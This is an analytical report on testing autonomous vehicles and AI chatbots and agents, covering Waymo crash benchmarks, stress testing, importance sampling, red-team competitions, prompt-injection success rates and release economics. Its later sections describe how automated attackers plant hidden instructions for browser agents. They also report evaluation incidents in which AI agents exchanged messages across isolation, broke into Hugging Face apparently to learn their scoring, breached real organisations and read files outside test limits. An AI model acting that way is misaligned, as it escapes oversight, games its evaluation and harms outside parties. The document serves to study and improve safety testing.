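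NIEON starts from the car's speed and position before the conflict, so it cannot show whether the car was already driving too fast. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 miles per hour before it braked and under 6 at contact. The company's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Police did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), which cautions that the comparison is "not that simple".

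NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. If the model behind Waymo's figure was NIEON, the figure doesn't help answer that question. Approaching slightly more slowly might have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre, so the braking that slowed the taxi from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles per hour, in the same distance. This calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded and the child was moving.

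### A reference driver that makes human mistakes

Waymo's newer reference driver is called ReD. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo.

The model estimates the motion of a vehicle ahead from how quickly its image grows, and it misses very slow growth, as people do. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it gives more weight to paths that obey the rules of the road, but it relaxes this assumption once the other driver breaks them. As a crash starts to look more likely, a measure of surprise builds up. When this reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans for braking and steering and picks the best one it finds. It also allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot to the brake. If the new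 plan turns out badly, surprise builds up again and the model makes another.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly or an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane. They then tested it, unchanged, in a third situation, where a car turns right into the driver's path. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

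The model also reproduced human failures. In one version of the oncoming-vehicle test, the other car heads straight for the driver and leaves no obvious way out. Most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 52%.

Waymo presents ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but that description fits poorly with a model that copies the mistakes ordinary drivers make under pressure. Most of those drivers crashed in the oncoming-vehicle test, so a car that beats ReD there has only done better than they did.

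The company also says that ReD can show how a competent driver avoids conflicts. This would fill the largest gap in NIEON, but the published comparisons with people cover only reactions to a conflict that has already begun. Each comparison involves only one other vehicle, which does not respond to the model's actions. Schumann and colleagues say that the model would need further work to represent how drivers notice a pedestrian stepping into the street. So the published work does not yet show that ReD could settle a case like the one in Santa Monica. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test the company's claims.

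### Letting software look for crashes

A fixed library repeats situations that somebody has already chosen. Adaptive stress testing makes a second program responsible for causing the crash. At each step of the simulation, this program can disturb the scene, for example by making a pedestrian speed up or adding noise to a sensor. Each disturbance has a probability, and the program looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a crash. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, it tries to maximise:

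Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ), provided that the sequence ends in a crash

Using logarithms turns a product of small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle. Suppose a crash would follow either one very odd movement by a pedestrian, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or four slightly odd movements in a row, each with an independent probability of 1 in 8. The four movements together have a probability of 1 in 4,096, so the program ranks that sequence higher. People who write scenarios by hand tend to think of the single dramatic event and miss the series of small ones.

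Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) developed the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues trained the search program by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error as it is rewarded for results. The program found crashes that were more likely to happen than those found by an older search technique, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

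One weakness is that the easiest crash to cause may be one that no driver could prevent, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of the car. Testers can change the reward so that the program looks for crashes in which the car did something wrong. The method also does not measure how often the car crashes, and many unlikely routes to a crash can together be more dangerous than the most likely one.

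### Importance sampling

To estimate the crash rate, testers can use importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight to correct for the extra tests of rare situations:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *I*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight is the probability of the situation on the road, *p*(*x*ᵢ), divided by its probability in the test, *q*(*x*ᵢ).

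Suppose that somebody runs out in one of every 10,000 encounters with a parked van, and that the car hits one runner in ten. The true rate is one collision per 100,000 encounters. A tester who simulates ordinary encounters needs about 10 million of them to see 100 collisions and estimate the rate to within about 10% (one standard error). Now let a runner appear in half of the simulated encounters. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. After 2,000 runs the tester expects about 1,000 runners and 100 collisions, so the estimate is:

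100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate, about as precise as before, from 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works badly if the tester is wrong about which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in 100,000 encounters when nobody runs out, which roughly doubles the true rate. The 1,000 runs without a runner have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate will typically be about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will show that it is wrong. If the crash does appear, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 50 times the true rate. Importance sampling is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but that doesn't make the result of a single test reliable.

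### A thousand times faster

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature. They trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Training is difficult because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and provides very little useful information. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they call the method dense.

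They then put a real automated car on two test tracks, one laid out as a highway and the other as city streets, and added simulated traffic to what its software perceived. They report that this method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. Taken at face value, that speedup would reduce the 275 million miles in the RAND study to between 2,750 and 275,000.

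I would be cautious about that conversion. The weights correct for the extra danger only if the researchers know how often people make each manoeuvre in real traffic, and they estimated this from driving data in which dangerous manoeuvres are rare. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the data suggest, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be about a third of the true rate, however many tests the car completes.

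Waymo does not use adaptive search in Collision Avoidance Testing. Kusano and colleagues object that a search finds different scenarios for each version of the software, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version is better. That is a good reason to keep a fixed library for regression tests, but a company can still search and add each crash that the search finds to the library. Waymo does something similar with failures from road tests and simulated deployments.

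### Whether the simulation can be trusted

Before each start of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same release candidate of its software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car also has to be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, which usually means it braked no earlier. With these requirements, Waymo tries to ensure that any errors in the simulator make the car look worse than it is.

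This check is sensible but limited. The car can safely hit only soft targets, so the tests use pedestrian and cyclist mannequins and provide little evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles. The collision totals could also match even if different scenarios end in a collision in the simulator and on the track.

Simulated people are harder to check for realism than simulated brakes. In a simple replay of recorded driving, other road users repeat what they did, even if the new software brakes where the old software did not. A following driver who would have slowed down in reality therefore hits the car in the simulation, which makes the new software look worse than it is. Simulated drivers that always give way make it look better than it is.

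Developers can train simulated drivers on recordings of real ones, and these models now predict routine driving well. Schumann and colleagues tried one of the leading models, ADAPT, on their oncoming-vehicle test, and it reproduced human behaviour poorly. They think this is partly because the training data contain few emergencies. If so, such models are least reliable in the situations that testers care about most. The researchers suggest using their own model to control simulated drivers, though it would first have to respond to other vehicles' actions.

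Even a perfectly realistic test of one car can miss what happens to a fleet, because stopping may be reasonable for one car that can't determine how to proceed but can close a neighbourhood when fifty cars do it. Fortune (2025) reports that a resident saw five Waymo taxis crowding the intersection outside his home during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. On 4 July 2026, over 100,000 people watched fireworks on the city's waterfront. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis then blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two taxis drove over exploding fireworks, and one of these caught fire. A crowd leaving a fireworks show on the Fourth of July is foreseeable, although Waymo calls such events "edge cases".

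### People who want the car to fail

In July 2025 about 50 people gathered at dusk on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and each ordered a Waymo. Riley Walz, the "tech prankster" in Hong's *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026), organised it. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Nobody took a ride, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025), so the attack cost about $250.

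Walz compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody overwhelms a website with requests. Nobody broke into anything, and Waymo would normally want to accept each request. Many cybersecurity rules deal with a different problem. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers in many countries to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. California requires companies to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. Complying with both would not necessarily prevent a company from sending 50 cars to the same dead end.

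Obstruction is harder to prevent because it exploits behaviour that makes the cars safe. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A car that drove off anyway would be more dangerous, so testers cannot just require it to keep moving. They could instead measure how quickly staff notice the problem and whether passengers can get away from someone who is threatening them.

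Tampering can also target what the car sees. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image-recognition model misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. But the model only classified one sign at a time, whereas a self-driving taxi may also have a map of stop sign locations. A tester therefore has to try the altered sign on a complete car to find out whether the stickers are dangerous.

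Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing don't handle such attacks well in their usual forms, because both rely on how likely an event is and an attacker deliberately does unlikely things. Fifty independent customers would almost never choose the same dead-end street at the same moment, so a search for the most likely failure would rank Walz's prank close to last. Testers could instead search for the failure that takes the least money, people and skill to cause. The prank would rank near the top of that search because it needed only $250 and no technical skill.

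Some of these tests would also catch ordinary mistakes. In May 2026, ten months after the San Francisco prank, residents of an Atlanta neighbourhood complained that empty Waymo taxis had been circling their cul-de-sacs for a couple of weeks. Stimson (2026), in *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, attributes this to an apparent routing problem. A video shows several of the cars causing a backup on one street. A simple test of how many cars the software will send into the same dead end could have exposed the problems in both cities.

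## Testing chatbots and AI agents that are already in use

Attacks on a language model consist mostly of text, so testers can produce thousands of them without a test track or crash dummies. Judging the results is harder than with a taxi, because a collision is obvious, but somebody often has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Keeping the tests current is also harder, because attackers keep inventing new methods, and a test that was demanding last year may be easy to pass now. Developers therefore combine several kinds of testers, who tend to find different things.

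### Expert red teams

Experts are most useful for finding failures that depend on understanding the whole product. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team found a way into a video-processing product through an outdated video-handling component, an ordinary software flaw. The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Automation helped the team test more widely, but it still needed people to judge harms when doing so required knowledge of medicine, language or culture.

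Companies also hire outside experts. Anthropic describes one such contract in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the model produce working attacks on software with publicly known flaws. It reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Four of these ended in a working attack, all with help from a second, weaker model.

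That problem is hard to fix because blocking the harmless-looking pieces would also block many legitimate users. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. This may be true, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

The main drawback of using experts is the time they need. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 testers spent over 5,000 hours on OpenAI's GPT-5, or about 12 hours each. Testers would have to repeat much of that work for a new version.

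Experts can also miss harms to people unlike themselves. A young engineer who is very good at extracting forbidden information may never think to test how a chatbot talks to a lonely pensioner. The 17 people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China were aged 20 to 35, and only two were women. Some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release.

### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can try far more variations than a person. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one to attack its browser assistant. The attacker writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the assistant on it and returns a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the instruction, and repeats this several times before producing a final version. Access to the assistant's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over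 outsiders, who cannot see it.

OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the assistant through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that the company's human red teamers had missed. But an attacker trained this way looks for outcomes that someone has chosen to reward. If nobody rewards it for getting the assistant to delete a shared calendar, it is unlikely to discover that the assistant can do so.

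Anthropic uses a similar method to test whether its models' safeguards prevent cyberattacks. Its automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times, is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack succeeded. These methods use a lot of computing power, but repeating them on a new version takes little extra human work, so they suit routine testing.

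### Competitions, bounties and outside institutes

Public competitions bring in people who think of attacks that the company's staff and software have not tried. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) describes one organised by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

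They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Some attacks worked on every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers published the test environment and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model. None of the 95 had worked on the closed models, so publishing them gave attackers relatively little help.

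*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. A developer who tests only what users type would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack.

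The prizes can be modest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes a competition that paid the top seven participants a total of $14,600, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Others could take over the $200 by finding a shorter attack, which rewards people for trimming one that already works, so the rules can affect what a competition finds. The organisers also choose the scenarios, which may leave out the product's weakest feature.

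A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they find and report. It can cover attacks on a live product that the organisers didn't think of, but people who find nothing often report nothing. A month without reports therefore doesn't show that the product is safe, because the reward may just be too small. Anthropic has run live bounties on its newest models, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that that model's bounty was still being set up. The card came out with the model on 24 July, so customers could use Opus 5 before its bounty had produced any results.

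Government institutes can contribute specialists and some independence. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's ability to attack simulated computer networks, and it worked with its American counterpart and Gray Swan on a shared prompt-injection benchmark. Institutes need the company's cooperation to test a model before release. They can test only a few models in depth, and their results may arrive too late to change much.

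### Anthropic's browser tests

OpenAI gives no success rates in its account of testing the browser assistant, so Anthropic's testing programme is easier to follow. Anthropic sells a Chrome extension and an agent called Claude Cowork, which can read pages and act on them much as ChatGPT can.

Testers build an environment containing a task and a page with a hidden instruction that the agent is sure to see. In the 2026 tests, the attacker gets ten attempts in each environment. A program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic then repeats the test with its strongest safeguards, called auto mode. One part of auto mode examines incoming material for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions.

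The table shows attack success rates for models that reason before acting.

| Test | Model | Attempts per environment | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 environments | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 environments | Opus 5 | 10 | 2.09% | 0% |
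| September 2026, 110 environments | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The 8.0% and 31.5% figures come from different tests, so the rise does not show that Claude became easier to fool. In the first test, Anthropic used an automated attacker and an earlier set of safeguards. The 2026 tests used attacks by professional red teamers. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same test in July, so the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% is much better evidence of an improvement.

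The zero success rates are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. None of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 with auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate, but ten attempts in the same environment probably are not independent. Counting each environment once gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the share of such environments where an attack would work.

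Even that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. For the September test, the red teamers developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the newer models. A real attacker could develop attacks against the current version with its safeguards in place.

The same test exposed a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. When a safeguard flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking or biology, it can pass the request to an older Claude model. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded without auto mode, 21 came after such a transfer. A safeguard against one danger had therefore made the product more vulnerable to another. Anthropic says it is working on how these safeguards interact.

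### How much the result depends on the attacker

Anthropic's coding tests show that a good result can change quickly when the attacks improve. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without the extra prompt-injection safeguards. In September the rate was 2.68%, probably because the test now included transfers to an older model. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model.

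Switching on the part of the safeguards that examines incoming material cut the stronger attacker's success rate sharply, to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, since Shade had trained on the same scenarios and repeated attempts might alert a real company. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as the risk to users. But the 0.56% is still unreliable, because it was low mostly due to the earlier attacker not being good enough to find weaknesses that were already there.

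The number of attempts matters as well. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the figure reached 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 86% after only ten:

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while almost all of them failed in others. An attacker who can choose the target will choose the easier scenarios.

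### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can check whether some attacks succeeded. If the goal was to send a file to a stranger, for example, it can look for the file in the simulated outbox. The rule for what counts as success still has to be chosen carefully. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, a human participant's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's original one, while the researchers' automated attacks had to make the agent complete only the attacker's task.

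Grading chatbot answers usually requires judgement. In one test, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs and then gave related practical details. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic counted them as failures because it had deliberately chosen strict grading. A more lenient grader could have passed them, and either grade is defensible.

Human graders can interpret such cases but are slow, and they disagree with each other. Companies therefore often use another language model as the grader. Its mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and that the grader misses 10% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It reports:

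90 real successes + 198 false alarms = 288, or about 2.9%

The reported rate is nearly three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the flagged cases are false alarms. If a fix then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls by only about 15%, to about 2.4%, and the developer might abandon a fix that works.

A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

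In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. People have to grade a sample themselves to learn the error rates. Checking the 288 flagged cases would remove the false alarms but not recover the ten missed successes, which are among the other 9,712 cases. A random sample of 500 of those cases would contain none of the missed successes about 60% of the time.

The grader may also miss the same mistakes as the tested model. In one of Anthropic's security tests, each model judged whether its own attack had used the intended flaw. Anthropic had checked this kind of judging against expert-reviewed cases, but a different model or a person would be a safer judge.

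Other errors come from the test's settings. Gray Swan discovered that a change in a default setting had left the model's reasoning on in some runs it had labelled as having reasoning off. For the computer-use test, the next system card corrected the reported success rate of attacks on Opus 5 without reasoning from 0.39% to 3.57%. These errors are especially likely in regression tests, because people tend to assume that a test they have run before still works the same way.

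### Why companies' success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test, or 1.4% with the newer safeguards. These figures can all be correct because they involve different tasks, attackers and numbers of attempts. For the same reason, comparing one of them with another company's figure would be almost no help in judging which product is safer.

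The success rate can also depend on how it is calculated. In the larger 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the overall rate as 12.7%. Both figures can be right only if the second uses a different denominator or weights the results differently.

A shared set of attacks makes the comparison fairer. On the benchmark that Gray Swan built from competition attacks, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 within 15 attempts and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the July card. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference. Anthropic notes that the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had them. Any such safeguards should have helped Claude's competitors.

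The choice of attacks can favour some models over others. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from the results. By September, Anthropic was reporting only on models that had not been targets in the competitions. The benchmark had also grown from 28 scenarios to 37, and the tests now included transfers to older models. The figure for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose to 4.8%, so even one model's results on successive versions of the benchmark need to be compared with care.

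A useful comparison would test every product with the same attacks, the same number of attempts, and the safeguards that customers get. It would also give attackers equal time to adapt to each product. If testers only reuse one set of attacks, a product may do well just because nobody has studied it closely.

### Turning a successful attack into a fix

When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, the company trains the assistant to ignore it, and this training concentrates on attacks that currently work. The company also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, safety instructions and the rules in the surrounding software. If it sees criminals using a technique on real users, it can imitate the technique in its own tests and look for related weaknesses.

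Some fixes limit the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, its AI assistant Gemini scans web pages and emails for hidden instructions, but no detector catches every one. Fixed rules outside the model therefore restrict which web addresses it can open or send information to. Testers can check these rules more thoroughly than a model's judgement because the rules give the same answer every time.

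A fix can also make the product less useful. A chatbot that refused every request would never give out harmful information, so developers also test whether it answers harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 by itself gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. Adding the instructions that accompany each conversation on Anthropic's website raised this to 99.53%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

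Developers then reuse the successful attacks as regression tests to check whether a later update has reopened a vulnerability. This works only if they keep some of the attacks out of training. Anthropic says its browser test environments never appear in training.

Old attacks also become less useful for measuring progress. In 2025, the best attacks from the larger competition produced nearly every targeted failure in most models within ten attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark based on these attacks because recent Claude models resisted almost all of them. Gray Swan now runs new competitions regularly and adds the results to its newer benchmark. Developers still have a reason to run the retired attacks occasionally, because a future model could be vulnerable to them.

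### When testing causes harm

An agent under test can do real damage if it reaches systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

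Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal alignment tests, caught the incidents. In a milder case, an outside partner saw versions of Fable 5.1 reading files outside a test's boundaries.

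OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. It also changed its own automated tests of cyber safeguards by isolating the test environment more strictly, adding a monitor to detect escapes, and improving its checks on the records of what models did. Two existing tasks no longer worked in the stricter environment, so Anthropic removed them and added seven others.

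Anthropic also now requires outside testers to leave its blocking safeguards on. This makes an accident less likely but the results harder to interpret. In Gray Swan's benchmark, an older model answered in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, so the overall score partly measured that model rather than Fable 5.1. Customers' requests would be passed to the older model in the same way, which makes the test more realistic for them.

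Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an artificial web for testing the browsing agent in Chrome, with thousands of simulated sites cut off from the real internet. Every test starts from the same state, so a file deleted in one run cannot affect the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users, so Google lets the agent enter a site's normal address and redirects it to the simulated version.

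Testing on copied websites also makes two versions of an agent easier to compare, because real websites change between tests. But the copies contain only the sites and features that their builders included, so they are better for regression tests than for finding out what an agent will do on a recently redesigned website.

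## Why delaying a release for testing costs a company money

For every extra day of testing, a company must pay for wages and computing power and wait longer for income from the new version. The testers find some faults before customers or attackers do. The simplest model of this tradeoff comes from ordinary software, and in that model a company can have sound financial reasons to test very little.

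### When another day of testing stops paying

Two software researchers, Goel and Okumoto, published the classic rule in 1980. They assume that a product starts with *a* faults and that each has the same small chance, *b*, of turning up on any day, so testers find many faults at first and fewer later. After *T* days, testers have found *a*(1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ) faults on average, and *a*e⁻ᵇᵀ remain.

A fault costs *c*₁ if the company fixes it before release and *c*₂ if it turns up afterwards. Each day of testing costs *c*₃. If the product stays in use long enough for all the remaining faults to turn up, the total cost is:

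*C*(*T*) = *c*₁*a*(1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ) + *c*₂*a*e⁻ᵇᵀ + *c*₃*T*

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)e⁻ᵇᵀ = *c*₃

The left side is the saving from one more day of testing, and the right side is what that day costs. Solving for *T* gives the rule:

*T* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃)

Suppose a product has 100 faults and testers find about 5% of the remaining faults each day (*b* = 0.05). Fixing a fault costs 1 before release and 10 after, and a day of testing costs 15. At first the testers find about five faults a day and save 9 on each, so a day of testing is worth 45. That value halves about every two weeks and falls to 15 after about 22 days. The company should release then, because further testing would cost more than it saves.

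Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) note in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that *c*₃, the daily cost of testing, can include the cost of delay. If delay loses the company 20 a day in sales, *c*₃ rises to 35 and the best testing time falls to about 5 days. If there are no lost sales but customers and bystanders bear half the cost of late faults, the company's own *c*₂ is 5 and it should test for about 6 days. If both apply, a day of testing saves the company at most 20 and costs it 35, so it does best not to test at all.

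| | Cost of a day | Company's cost per late fault | Best testing time | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 10 | 22 days | 33 |
| Lost sales | 35 | 10 | 5 days | 78 |
| Others bear half | 15 | 5 | 6 days | 75 |
| Both | 35 | 5 | None | 100 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Raising the daily cost from 15 to 35 shortens the best testing time by about 17 days, or to zero if it was already shorter than that, whatever a late fault costs. A company that should have tested for 92 days should still test for 75. Lost sales are therefore most likely to eliminate testing where late faults cost the company little.

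What is best for the company may also be bad for everyone else. If the lost sales go to a rival with an equally good product, society loses little from the delay and would still be better off with about 22 days of testing.

### What the rule leaves out

In the model, faults turn up at random, but attackers look for the most profitable ones and exploit them repeatedly. A fault that turns up late can therefore cost far more than an average one. Attackers also invent methods the testers haven't thought of, and running the same tests for longer won't find those.

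In the model, the number of faults can only fall. In a real product, repairs, retraining and changes in the surroundings, such as a new road layout, can all add new faults, so there is no single day on which testing is finished.

The model also uses an average cost, so one rare but very expensive fault can greatly change the best testing time. Suppose one of the 100 faults would cost 10,000 instead of 10, and the testers are as likely to find it as any other. The average cost of a late fault rises to about 110, and the best testing time rises from 22 days to 72. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying 1,000, it has a financial reason to test for only 37 days, because other people would bear the rest of the loss.

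Companies also have to estimate the number of faults while they are still testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* tests this on a record of 397 software faults, with invented costs, updating the estimates as the faults came in. A company that released the product the first time the estimates favored release would have stopped less than 40% of the way to the best release time and paid about 21% more than necessary. If it had waited until about the 42nd check, the extra cost would have been under 1%. This is one dataset, but it suggests waiting until the estimates have favored release for a while.

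### How much a delay costs in practice

Most available estimates are old and concern products other than AI. *New Product Development*, a paper on the tradeoff between a product's performance and its launch date, cites a 1989 estimate that each day of delay in launching a new $10,000 car model cost $1 million in profit. It also cites a McKinsey study in which companies that shipped products six months late lost an average of 33% of their after-tax profit.

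*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* found that, across 101 companies that announced a delay to a new product, the announcement reduced the company's market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119 million in 1991 dollars. Some of that fall probably reflects what investors inferred from the delay, such as serious problems with the product. These companies had also missed a date they had promised, so a company that doesn't announce its launch dates may lose less.

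These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of a two-week delay to a chatbot update. Paying subscribers may barely notice such a delay unless a competitor releases something much better in the meantime.

### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies have another reason to release early, because sending a repair to a million customers costs little more than sending it to one. *Sell First, Fix Later* models this choice and finds that a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release a product with more bugs and patch it afterwards. But in that model, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. More testing isn't always better, because customers could have been using the product while it was being tested.

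An earlier version of the model, in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), includes a rival. The company with the more valuable product then enters the market sooner than a monopolist would and has more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patches.

*Patching the Cloud* models software that a vendor runs on its own servers, the way chatbots are also delivered. In this model, the vendor earns the most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and repairing a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. Goel and Okumoto's rule would instead have such a vendor test for longer. Making a company pay for more of the damage may therefore not be enough to make it test longer.

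Patching also works much better for some failures than for others. A patch can fix a broken button for everyone, but it cannot retrieve a private document that the assistant has already sent to a stranger. A patch may also fail to fix the problem. NHTSA is still investigating whether Waymo's school-bus update worked.

### What rivals add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The paper is about the race to build the first very powerful AI, but it says the model also applies to other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

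Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The "enmity", *e*, is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

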